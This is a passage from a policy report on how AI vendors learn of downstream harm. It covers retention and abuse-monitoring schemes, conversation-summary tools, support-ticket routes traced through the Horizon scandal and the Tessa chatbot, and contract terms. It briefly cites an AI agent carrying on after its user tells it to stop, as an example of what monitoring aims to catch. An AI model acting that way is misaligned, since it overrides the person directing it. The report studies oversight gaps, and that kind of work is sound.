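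Anthropic has not said whether it also receives a summary of each flag. It can still take some action, because its usage policy, its instant checks on each request and its enforcement systems continue to apply. But if an alert goes only to the customer, Anthropic learns about a pattern of misuse when the customer decides to report it. This works well when an outsider has broken into the customer's account, because the customer wants help, but badly when the misuse is the customer's own policy. For example, an employer that had instructed a tool to mark down older applicants would receive an alert about its own conduct, if the system looked for such instructions at all.

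Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese technology news service CBINEWS that, in his view, Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He added that ZDR moves the work of investigation to the customer but does not reduce it. EFS has since brought Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

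OpenAI, meanwhile, may withdraw zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. This would bring it closer to Anthropic's original position. Under one replacement, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted form and lets automated systems review flagged content and a sample of other requests, but no employee may read it unless the law requires that. Under another, Safety Retention, employees may read what the classifiers flag. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

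Outsiders cannot easily check the privacy claims. Software has to decrypt text before scanning it, wherever the text is stored, so a promise that employees cannot see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems cannot. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* made this point when the two plans became public, and added that neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for what counts as unsafe. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper on PSP for September, and its documentation now refers customers to it.

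Some tools that could make such promises checkable already exist. *Confidential computing* processes data in a sealed part of a computer's hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. *Remote attestation* lets the customer verify which program is running there. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that these methods offer stronger guarantees than a policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. In an appeal, for example, a vendor that can't read the evidence must either trust its classifier or ask the customer for the text.

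Neither system is yet in general use. OpenAI planned to start rolling out PSP in September, and by November its documentation offered it to ZDR customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. On 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still said the company would introduce EFS in phases. The temporary ZDR covers eligible customers' "own internal business applications", so a company that sells a hiring tool to others would not automatically qualify. However, Anthropic lets certain products extend the option to their own business customers. On Bedrock, the arrangement lasts until 31 December 2026. AWS will then go back to keeping all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and it plans to let customers in the programme use their own storage and keys.

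The Stack stresses that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Both new systems therefore let automated checks find more than they could under ordinary ZDR, but the vendor's own staff can find out less than they could from ordinary 30-day logs.

### Summaries of many conversations

Besides monitoring for particular kinds of dangerous misuse, developers have built tools that show how people use their models in general, without an employee reading individual conversations.

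*Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes an early system of this kind, which Anthropic published in 2024. Claude first reads each conversation, notes features such as its language and writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out anything that could identify a person. A second program turns the summaries into vectors and groups those whose vectors are close together. Claude then gives each group a title and description and sorts the groups into a hierarchy. The system drops groups that represent too few people. An analyst might see how many conversations concerned cover letters, but would not see the letters.

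Tamkin and colleagues applied this to a million conversations from Anthropic's consumer plans and found that writing software was the most common use. The tool also revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, in which no single conversation obviously broke the rules. It exposed false alarms too. For example, a classifier had flagged job seekers because the CVs they wanted advice on contained personal information.

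Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report extended the method to a million records from its API, describing business use in detail for the first time. In 77 percent of the records, the customer had delegated a task to the model rather than working through it with the model, compared with about half of conversations on the consumer service. This matters for downstream harm because people have fewer chances to notice a mistake in a delegated task.

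*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds *differential privacy* to such summaries, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published result. Clio relies instead on instructions to a model and on minimum group sizes, which work in practice but don't guarantee such a limit.

A developer could learn from summaries like these that its model is used to screen job applicants, which it might not otherwise know. The summaries are much less likely to reveal that one screening tool works badly. The rule that protects privacy by dropping small groups can also hide a fault confined to one business account, even if that account serves 50 employers and thousands of applicants. A later analysis also can't include text that nobody stored, so it may leave out customers with ZDR, who often handle the most sensitive information.

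### Harm that happens after the output

All of these methods examine text that goes into or comes out of a model, which is enough to detect some harms. One problem OpenAI hopes PSP will catch is an AI agent carrying on after its user tells it to stop. Both the instruction and the agent's later actions appear in the model's inputs and outputs.

A wrongful rejection, by contrast, may not be apparent from the log. For the request at the start of this section, the log would contain a CV, a job description and a score of 62. If a parser had dropped the applicant's latest job before the CV reached the developer, the logged CV would lack that job, and the score might be reasonable for the text the model received. If the employer's cut-off was the problem, the log would end before the employer applied it. If the score itself was wrong, a reader would need to know how well the applicant could have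 done the job to recognise the error.

Reading cases would help little in the worked example, where the tool wrongly rejected 400 people and correctly rejected 20,000. A reviewer who read 100 of these rejections at random would see about two wrong ones and would have no reliable way to recognise them.

Bias would be easier to look for, at least in principle. A developer with 30 days of logs could compare the scores of applicants with typically male and female names, or change the name on a CV and run it again. But OpenAI keeps its logs to enforce its usage policies and reduce harmful use, and Anthropic names cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials as the dangers for EFS. Neither company describes searching for unequal outcomes. The developer would also test only its own stage, so it would miss any bias that appears only when the stages are combined.

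Harm may also come to light only after the developer has deleted the relevant records. Suppose an insurer uses a model to summarise a patient's medical file, and the summary leaves out a diagnosis. A claims officer refuses payment two weeks later, and the patient appeals after three months. By then a developer with the default 30-day log has deleted the prompt and the summary. Job applicants in the United States generally have at least 180 days to file a discrimination charge with the federal authorities, so the log may be gone before they file too. A 30-day log is far more useful for finding attackers, who send their requests close together, than for an investigation that begins with a letter of refusal. The insurer may still have the summary, but then the developer depends on the insurer to send it.

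Longer retention would help with these cases, but the records would contain the medical files and CVs of people who never agreed to let a model developer keep them. Any stored record can also leak or become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025, the court in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. Short retention may well be better for most affected people, who will never make a complaint, but it is worse for those who are harmed.

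Developers publish little of what they know about their customers' use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, with new questions about usage data and monitoring. The average fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. The use and impact of models after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power. Because the Index measures disclosure, a developer that watches its customers' use closely but keeps the results to itself could still score low. Researchers and regulators cannot tell from outside whether a low-scoring developer is monitoring use privately or not monitoring it.

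Better access to logs would not help if nobody recorded the outcome. In a 2025 survey of record-keeping for AI systems, only 9 percent of responses reported recording information about other people affected by the outcomes. In the hiring chain, the affected person would be the applicant.

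## How complaints pass through customer support

A vendor's logs rarely show what happened to a job applicant, so the vendor usually depends on complaints to learn about harm. Companies that sell software to other organisations mostly handle complaints as *support tickets*, records that staff classify, pass between teams and eventually close. A vendor generally accepts tickets only from people its customer has registered, such as IT administrators. A job applicant or patient first has to persuade the customer to open one.

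### From the applicant to the engineer

Suppose a parser drops the latest job from an applicant's CV, and the applicant writes to the employer to say the rejection must be a mistake. The complaint might take the following route, which is typical of business software but does not describe any particular company.

| Where the complaint is | Who can send it there | Likely classification | What can close it |
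|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's recruitment inbox | The applicant | Appeal against a hiring decision | A standard reply that the decision is final |
| Employer's IT staff | A recruiter | Question about the software | "The tool is running normally" |
| Vendor's support desk | The employer's registered contacts | Request for help, fault or suggestion | A known workaround, or "user error" |
| Vendor's engineers | The vendor's support staff | Bug or intended behaviour | "Cannot reproduce", or "works as designed" |

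Someone acting in good faith could close the complaint at any of these steps. The support desk might decide that the applicant should have sent a single-column CV and close the complaint as "user error". "Works as designed" means that the software did what its engineers intended. That is true whenever ordinary, permitted use causes harm, so a ticket about two filters that discriminate only in combination could reach the right engineer and still be closed.

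The complaint also changes as people retell it. The applicant writes about a job missing from the CV, the recruiter asks IT why a score looks low, and IT asks the vendor whether the scoring service is working. Support desks usually deal first with faults that stop the customer's staff from working, and a wrong score doesn't stop them. If the language model is at fault, the software vendor must open its own ticket with the model developer or the cloud provider. The employer doesn't have to pass the complaint on at all unless a contract requires it.

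### Two helplines for one shortfall

The fullest public record of such a route concerns Horizon, a non-AI accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. ICL Pathway, which later became part of Fujitsu, supplied it. Many branches belonged to *sub-postmasters*, who ran them under contract and had to account for the cash and stock. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster liable.

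In the Horizon case, Fujitsu was the vendor, the Post Office was the customer, and the sub-postmasters were the end users and the people harmed. Unlike a rejected job applicant, they could see the wrong figure on the screen and had a helpline to ring. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), they began complaining almost as soon as the system arrived. Even so, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that did not exist.

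In *Signed Witness Statement of Stephen Paul Parker*, Parker (2018) told the High Court how the support route worked. He ran Fujitsu's support for Horizon and gave evidence for the Post Office. The judge later called that evidence "wholly unsatisfactory", so the statement is best read as Fujitsu's own account of its procedures.

A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall first rang the Post Office's helpline. Fujitsu ran a separate helpdesk, with about 80 staff, for hardware or software problems. Behind the helpdesks, a second line of staff looked up known problems and applied simple fixes. A third line of about 30 specialists investigated suspected faults, and a fourth line of programmers changed the code.

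Shortfalls did not fit easily into this system. Parker thought they concerned how the branch did its business, and said it was not the specialists' role to routinely investigate discrepancies. The Post Office's helpline tried to help branches find the cause, but could not always do so. For example, if a clerk entered a £100 deposit but handed the customer £100 instead of taking it, the helpline could not identify the mistake. The Post Office could also see only copies of the branch's data, whereas Fujitsu could examine the originals. Parker said that when helpline staff could not explain a loss, they often told Fujitsu that it looked like a software problem, and he thought most of these referrals were mistaken.

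Probably only a few percent of helpdesk calls reached the specialists, who received 27,005 incidents between 2001 and 2004, or about 563 a month. This estimate compares different periods, because Fujitsu's records of helpdesk calls start only in December 2008, when the helpdesk took 13,225 calls. The specialists passed on about 14 percent of their incidents, some to the programmers and some back to the helpdesks.

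The specialists gave each incident a code when they closed it. In those four years they coded 10.9 percent as potential user error, 8.3 percent as potential software error and 35.3 percent as "known issue / work around". Parker offered the 8.3 percent as evidence that software faults were a small part of the work, but a known issue may well be a software fault too. Parker also reported that each code was the technician's subjective view and that nobody later checked the codes for consistency.

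Richard Roll, who worked among the specialists in those years, said that when they could not explain a discrepancy, they assumed the sub-postmaster was to blame. Parker denied this but agreed that user error was the staff's first hypothesis. If they found no evidence against Horizon, they might tell the Post Office that "all indications are that the branch has made a mistake". A technician who starts by suspecting user error is likely to blame the user whenever the evidence is incomplete.

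### How a £4,000 fault acquired the code "User"

The High Court examined individual support tickets in a case that about 555 claimants brought against the Post Office. *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) follows several of the tickets from the first report to the closing code.

In March 2010, a sub-postmaster tried to move £4,000 between two stock units, which Horizon used to track a branch's cash and goods. The system crashed and printed two receipts, and the first unit then showed a loss of £4,000. The incident reached Fujitsu's specialists two days later. Within a week they had planned a correction to the branch's accounts, giving "a system fault" as the reason.

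They still could not fully explain the fault. On 23 April, after seven weeks of tests and arguments about priority, one employee wrote that they had done as much as they could and suggested marking the ticket as a duplicate of another. The same day, somebody changed the recorded cause to "General – User". A colleague who had sent the ticket on for investigation then rejected the closure because a duplicate meant "a black mark against me", and did not mention the blame placed on the sub-postmaster. Fujitsu closed the ticket in May under a code for a released software fix.

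Fraser found nothing to suggest that the user had caused the problem. He also found other tickets that Fujitsu had recorded as user error even though engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had ruled that out. These tickets came to court because the parties thought them important, so we can't tell from them how often this happened. Still, they show that a count of closing codes, like the one in Parker's statement, can be badly misleading. An AI vendor that measured harm by counting tickets coded "bug" would have the same problem.

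Latif, a sub-postmaster who had trained others for the Post Office, testified for the claimants that a £2,000 transfer had failed in a very similar way in 2015. The Post Office maintained that this could not have happened, a position Fraser compared to insisting that the earth is flat.

### What Fujitsu knew and what it passed on

Sometimes Fujitsu told the Post Office about a fault but not the branch. In November 2007, Horizon recorded a sale of $1,000 in foreign currency, worth £484, without the matching payment. Fujitsu's specialists inserted a second entry to cancel the first, with the Post Office's approval. One of them noted that the branch was unaware of the problem and that "it's best that the branch is not advised". The branch's accounts then showed a loss of $1,000. A specialist called the loss genuine, but Fraser concluded that Fujitsu's correction had caused it.

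A Fujitsu witness argued that it was up to the Post Office whether to tell a sub-postmaster. Vendors and their customers commonly divide responsibility this way, which leaves the person with the most at stake dependent on both. In this case, neither side produced evidence that anyone had told the branch.

Fujitsu's staff also kept a *Known Error Log*, a searchable collection of symptoms, causes and workarounds. It helped technicians answer later calls, but it was a poor way to measure harm. Parker explained that each entry had room for one incident number, and nobody had to add to the entry when the problem came back. A reader therefore could not tell from an entry how many branches a fault had affected. Technicians also deleted entries that no longer helped them support the current system.

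Other records had the same weakness. Fujitsu's 2015 review of a fault called the Dalmellington bug omitted the number of branches affected, the duration and the sums involved. Fujitsu had drawn up a procedure for collating such information, but one of its witnesses said the company had not put it into practice. Fraser pointed out that the Post Office had to know about bugs before it could agree to repairs.

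The Post Office seems to have known little about the log. In 2017, its barrister told the court that the log belonged to Fujitsu, was outside the Post Office's control and dealt with matters such as a printer that needed a kick. The Post Office was repeating what Fujitsu had told it. Experts for both sides then used the log to find bugs, and the Post Office's own expert accepted 11 of them. In October 2019, after the trial had ended, the Post Office disclosed another 5,000 entries that Fujitsu had said it had not kept. Fraser ruled that the Post Office's contract had entitled it to see the log all along.

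### What sub-postmasters and courts heard

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch of Horizon that it could produce false losses. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known. Fujitsu had told some people at the Post Office about some faults. The Post Office nonetheless publicly "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate, and between 2000 and 2013 it relied on that data to prosecute people in England and Wales.

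Senior managers could also discourage bad news by the way they asked for information. In January 2015, the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, was preparing to appear before a parliamentary committee. She asked colleagues whether anyone could access Horizon remotely, and added "I need to say no it is not possible". Staff drafted an answer stating that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu could edit a branch's transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. This was false, because Fujitsu could insert transactions that looked as though the sub-postmaster had made them.

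The High Court heard the same denial at first. Roll said in a witness statement that Fujitsu's specialists had inserted transactions without telling branches, and Parker called this misleading. Fujitsu's witnesses accepted that Roll was right only in January 2019, after he gave a second statement. Fujitsu had held the information for almost two decades, and it took a former employee's evidence in a lawsuit to bring it out.

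Better reporting alone would not have solved this problem, because the Post Office often refused to believe what it heard. In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), it admitted to a mindset that Horizon had no bugs and that any problems came from user error or dishonesty. It also had money at stake, because sub-postmasters owed the full amount of any shortfall they had caused but nothing if the software had caused it. An employer that rejects an applicant has no comparable debt to recover, though it may still prefer not to reopen its decisions.

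Months after the judgment, Computer Weekly's *Subpostmasters still in the dark about live Horizon errors* reported that the Post Office was still not telling sub-postmasters about all known errors, and that they had trouble reaching the helpline. The Post Office's *Historic KELS Determination and Closure* records that it later reviewed old log entries that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had identified as potentially harmful to sub-postmasters. Fujitsu (2025) repeated its apology when the inquiry published the first volume of its report, which covers the human impact and compensation. In July 2026, the inquiry was giving people it criticises a chance to respond before it publishes the remaining volumes together.

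### The Tessa chatbot

The Post Office and Fujitsu agreed on which system they were running, but in a 2023 American case, a charity and its AI vendor disagreed about whether the charity knew how its chatbot had changed.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa, which the company Cass operated. Researchers had designed it to give prewritten replies. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to count calories and lose weight. The Daily Dot reported that a NEDA executive called her account a lie, then deleted the comment after seeing screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline, and its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that more than 2,500 people had used the chatbot and that the charity had not seen such replies before.

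Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a 2022 upgrade had let Tessa use generative AI to answer questions, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson replied that nobody had told NEDA about it and that the charity would not have approved it. Outsiders cannot settle this without the contract and the correspondence. But if Thompson was right, NEDA's staff were judging complaints by how Tessa worked before the upgrade, and a report of improvised diet advice would have sounded impossible to them.

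### Why AI faults are hard to reproduce

Before engineers repair a fault, they usually try to *reproduce* it, which means making it happen again under observation. Fujitsu could not fully explain the £4,000 error even though it ran the whole system. To reproduce a language model's answer, a company needs the exact prompt, the same model and the same settings. It may still get a different answer, because models usually generate text partly at random.

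Complaints often leave out part of the prompt. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a model receives with each request and that takes precedence over what the user writes. The model developer can write one layer of these instructions and the software vendor another. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that most parties see only their own layer, and that in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know the full set. Asking the model does not help much, because some system prompts include an instruction to keep them confidential. The developer's servers process the software vendor's layer, but under zero data retention nobody can look it up afterwards.

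Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. In 40 scenarios about allocating resources, putting it there could also shift the models' rankings further from the baseline.

The experiment implies that an engineer may fail to reproduce a complaint when testing the model without the customer's system prompt, although it did not involve support tickets or CVs. Suppose a hiring tool's system prompt describes the applicants as recent graduates, and an older applicant complains about a low score. If an engineer pastes the CV into an ordinary chat window without that description, the model may give a reasonable score, and the engineer may close the ticket as "cannot reproduce".

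The model may also have changed since the complaint. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that affects how a deployed system behaves but that its provider does not publicly link to a named version and date. A provider might replace the model itself, or alter a safety filter, a system prompt or the rule that decides which model handles a request. Customers can also keep requesting a model by the same name through documented updates, as DeepSeek's could with "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months.

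Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model developers on 29 questions about what they disclose after release. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. The results relevant to a support ticket were mixed:

| What the developer discloses or allows | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names that include a date or version | 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
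| Documents how customers can request one fixed version | 5 |
| Lists which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the running model is the one in its safety tests | 0 |

Release notes covered new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. At most four of the nine developers documented how behaviour changed with each version. A customer that notices worse scores may therefore be unable to tell whether the model or the applicants changed.

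Reseller clouds make the comparison even harder. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can answer differently on each. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. During that time, a Bedrock customer could have complained about a model that Anthropic no longer offered directly.

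One researcher did the scoring using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so it cannot show how often models change without notice or how many complaints failed because of such changes. A developer may know exactly what it changed and when, but its support staff can use that knowledge only if the customer recorded which version it was using and when.

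The missing information is not technically difficult to provide. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model by a code computed from its contents and keeps older versions available, so a customer that noted the code when a fault occurred could run the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to parts such as system prompts and filters and disclose each one within a fixed time. Such a log would at least narrow down what a support engineer has to test.

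### From reports to repairs

A vendor that receives a clear report and reproduces the fault must still decide whether one person's bad experience justifies changing the product. AI vendors publish little about how they decide this, and the best evidence comes from interviews with people who asked users for reports. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried to involve users in finding harmful behaviour in their AI products. The researchers also worked with them to design the report they would most like to receive.

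The practitioners valued these reports because users notice things that a company's own testers miss. Someone from the affected group may recognise an insult or a stereotype that an engineer would not. Because what users notice depends on their background, the companies found it hard to recruit the right people. They also struggled to guide the users, because detailed instructions could steer them towards problems the team already had in mind.

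The reports were hard to turn into fixes because product teams like to know how many users agree that something is wrong, and a majority vote can hide the bias they are looking for. If nine out of ten reviewers see nothing wrong with a reply and the tenth belongs to the group it demeans, the majority will vote to leave it alone. A support desk that ranks faults by the number of complaints makes a similar mistake. In the earlier example of 400 wrongful rejections, the vendor received two valid complaints and ten unfounded ones, so it would have learned almost nothing from a simple count.

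Some practitioners wanted users' reports as evidence to persuade their colleagues to work on fairness. They also described obstacles inside their companies, including fear of bad publicity, concerns about privacy and legal risk, and profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. The study had only 12 interviewees, all from companies that had already sought such reports, so it probably understates how hard it is for an unsolicited complaint to lead to a fix. The companies were also hearing from users of their products, who can at least describe what they saw on the screen, while a rejected applicant can usually describe only the rejection letter.

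## What contracts require, allow and forbid

An employer that discovers its screening tool has wrongly rejected someone usually does not have to report it. Some laws require reports, but otherwise the employer has to tell the software vendor only if their contract says so, and the vendor has to tell the model developer only if the contract between those two says so. The standard business terms that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon publish cover passwords, payment and copyright at length but require very little concerning harm to other people. Large customers often negotiate private contracts, so the published terms are a better guide to what small and medium-sized customers agree to than to what large ones do.

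### Whether a customer must report harm

If the software vendor finds that the model marks down applicants with career breaks, and that women have lost jobs as a result, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not require it to tell Anthropic about the applicants. The vendor must promptly notify Anthropic if it believes its account "has been compromised" or is under attack, but any feedback is at its "sole discretion". The terms are dated 17 June 2025 and were still in place in October 2026, according to *Unilateral Suspension Right*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.

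Buying through a reseller cloud does not change this. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of its own models there, under August 2025 terms that contain the same narrow duty. A software vendor on Bedrock therefore has a contract with Anthropic as well as with AWS, even though its data stays with AWS.

In May 2025, OpenAI's agreement with business customers required them to report unauthorised access to their accounts or OpenAI's services, but not harm. OpenAI has since replaced it with an agreement that ConductAtlas dates to 1 January 2026, so the wording may have changed. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, add rules for AI agents that spend money. Customers must watch their accounts and "promptly raise any errors" with the bank or payment provider. The terms do not require customers to report these errors to OpenAI, which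 could correct the agent.

Under AWS's June 2026 customer agreement, a customer that learns an end user has broken the rules must immediately suspend that user. AWS does not ask the customer to report the violation, so AWS may never find out about it.

Microsoft comes closest to requiring customers to report misuse. Version 2.0 of its code of conduct for business AI services, from April 2025, asks customers who suspect abusive or illegal use, or use that infringes other people's rights, to "please report it through the Reporting Portal immediately". It also asks for evidence and any technical details the service returned. An earlier version, *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, told customers only that they "can report" such use. The word "please" leaves it unclear whether the newer request is binding, although Microsoft describes the code as a set of requirements. The request also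 concerns abuse and violations of rights, so a customer could reasonably think it doesn't cover a parser that drops jobs from CVs.

| Vendor | Version | What the customer must report | What it may report, or the vendor asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Terms of June 2025; usage policy of November 2026 | A compromised account or an attack on the service | Inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs |
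| OpenAI | Agreement of May 2025, since replaced | Unauthorised access | Any feedback |
| Microsoft | Code of conduct of April 2025 | Arguably, suspected abuse or violations of rights | Evidence and technical details |
| Amazon | Agreement of June 2026; AI policy of January 2025 | Its intended uses and its compliance, if AWS asks | Any suggestions |

### Rules for the customer's own users

All four vendors make customers follow a usage policy and hold them responsible if their users break it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, covers screening and ranking job candidates. A qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI produced it. In an earlier update, Anthropic limited such requirements to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses.

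Telling applicants about the AI could reduce the first loss in the worked example, where only a quarter of wrongly rejected applicants suspected an error. But customers do not have to name Anthropic or its model, and an applicant who knows only that "AI" was involved has no reason to write to Anthropic's email address for reports of biased or harmful outputs.

Human review could catch some errors before they do harm, but it takes time. In the worked example, the tool rejects 20,400 people, rightly or wrongly. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,700 hours, or 34 hours per employer. Employers buy screening tools largely to avoid this work, and a model developer has no routine way of knowing whether they do it. Even a careful reviewer who finds a mistake may correct it without reporting it.

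Microsoft also requires customers to give users ways to report problems, and to respond reasonably to those reports. This may bring more complaints to the customer, but Microsoft does not require the customer to forward them.

A usage policy can discourage customers from reporting harm. Microsoft forbids use of its AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals", and customers that break this rule may lose access. The rule gives Microsoft grounds to act against misuse it already knows about, but a customer that reports an injury may be admitting to a breach.

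### The right to ask questions

Vendors can also ask customers for information. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests about their compliance with its usage policy, and AWS's January 2025 policy on responsible AI requires customers to explain their intended uses on request. Because Anthropic's policy forbids discriminatory practices, Anthropic could plausibly ask a hiring-software company for its selection rates by sex. This kind of clause is the best suited to informing a vendor of harm, but the vendor must suspect a problem before it asks. Neither company's terms give it a general right to check the answer by inspecting a customer's records.

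Formal inspection mostly means customers inspecting vendors. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer could request a copy of an independent auditor's report once a year. The report covered OpenAI's security controls, so a hospital could use it to judge whether outsiders could steal its data, but not whether the model's advice had harmed a patient.

### Confidentiality and the use of customer data

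Anthropic treats prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. It may use them only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the contract, and may share them only with its own staff, agents and advisers who need them. If one employer's prompts revealed a fault, Anthropic could not show those prompts to the other 49 employers. It could, however, reproduce the fault with an invented CV and warn everyone, because confidentiality does not cover information it develops independently.

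Restrictions on using customer data also affect misuse and malfunction differently. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but needed explicit consent to use it to develop or improve its services. For example, it could search a recruiter's logs for instructions to mark down older applicants. If the same logs showed that the model misread foreign qualifications, OpenAI would apparently need consent to use those CVs to improve the model. Anthropic's terms forbid it to train models on business customers' content. AWS promises to use content only to run its services or obey the law, but its terms for individual services take precedence over that promise.

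Feedback clauses ease some of these restrictions by letting Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS use suggestions that customers volunteer. A customer can describe a fault in general terms and leave out the CV. The vendor is allowed to act on that description, but the fault is harder to reproduce without the CV.

Confidentiality may also keep information from passing down the supply chain to customers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that suppliers' knowledge of risks stays with them, "most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality". They infer this from how the chain works, not from measurements. If they are right, this confidentiality also reduces reporting, because a customer that hasn't been told about a known fault is less likely to recognise it and more likely to blame its own staff.

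### Who pays

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses, which in these contracts usually come from an outsider's claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all promise to defend customers against certain claims that their services infringe intellectual property, such as copyright. In return, they want prompt notice of the claim. AWS makes written notice a condition of its help, and Anthropic can refuse to help if late notice seriously damages the defence.

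If an employer is sued over a copyrighted passage in a job advertisement that the model wrote, the employer therefore has a strong financial reason to tell the developer quickly. If a rejected applicant sues the same employer for discrimination, these promises do not apply, so the employer does not have that reason to report the suit. Vendors already have a clause that gets customers to report copyright claims, so they know how to write one.

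Customers also indemnify vendors. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they submit or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement went further and included any claim related to an application the customer had built. AWS's customers must cover any outsider's claim about how they or their users used the services, and must pay for the time AWS employees spend answering related subpoenas. If a job applicant sued a model developer over a hiring tool, the developer would learn of the harm from the lawsuit, but the company that sold the tool might have to pay the claim.

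Liability caps also shift to customers the losses from faults that the AI vendor doesn't know about. Each of these three vendors generally limits what it owes a customer to about what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose a software company spends $60,000 a year on a model, and a fault in the model costs it $2 million in refunds and lost contracts. The company could recover at most $60,000, and perhaps nothing for the lost contracts, because the terms also exclude lost profits. The cap does not bind the applicant, who has signed no contract.

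Anthropic's liability limit applies even if a customer warned it that the damage was possible. A warning therefore adds little to what Anthropic could owe that customer, which gives Anthropic less reason to avoid such warnings but also less reason to seek them. OpenAI's 2025 liability cap had an exception for gross negligence, which a file of ignored complaints might help to prove.

### What happened with health records

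Hospitals had a similar problem with electronic health records, the software in which they keep patients' notes, prescriptions and test results. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) describes contracts that left vendors almost free of liability, even when hospital staff had followed the vendors' instructions exactly. Vendors reasoned that doctors and nurses, as trained professionals, should catch the software's mistakes. Contracts could also stop hospitals from telling others about faults.

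Such clauses stopped a hospital from discussing faults with other hospitals, though it could still report them to its vendor. Each hospital might therefore treat a shared fault as a problem only it had, as the employers in the worked example would. The clauses also spared vendors the pressure that comes when outsiders know about a fault. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded in *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2011) that contractual restrictions discouraged users from sharing information about risks. In 2015, Politico obtained 11 contracts between health systems and major vendors, and found that 10 of them could keep large amounts of information from the public.

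The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 restricted gag clauses in health software contracts, and the US health department issued detailed rules in 2020. Vendors that want federal certification for their software may not stop customers from discussing the software's usability, its security or their experience of using it, with limited exceptions such as protecting intellectual property. Reports of unsafe conditions to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations have the strongest protection. The rules also required vendors to tell customers that they would not enforce old clauses that broke the rules.

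The law clearly changed what vendors may put in a contract. Its effect on patients is much harder to establish, because the old contracts were mostly secret and nobody knows how many warnings they suppressed. If reports rose afterwards, that could mean the software had become worse or that staff were less afraid to report problems.

There is reason to expect the rules to have a modest effect. For *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Association With Patient Harm* (2018), Howe, Adams and colleagues searched 1.735 million safety reports, mainly from Pennsylvania, filed before the rules existed. Only 1,956 both named a health-record vendor or product and described possible harm to a patient, and 557 of those explicitly suggested that the software's usability had contributed. These reports went to safety systems, where a ban on public discussion should have mattered less.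 Permission to speak does not help when a nurse records a wrong dose without realizing that a confusing screen caused the error.

Today's AI terms are more open in that customers of Anthropic and OpenAI own the outputs they receive, so a hospital could generally publish a dangerous answer as long as it protected patients' privacy. But OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbade either side from making public statements about their relationship without permission, which might make a hospital hesitate to name OpenAI.

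### Public buyers that write their own clauses

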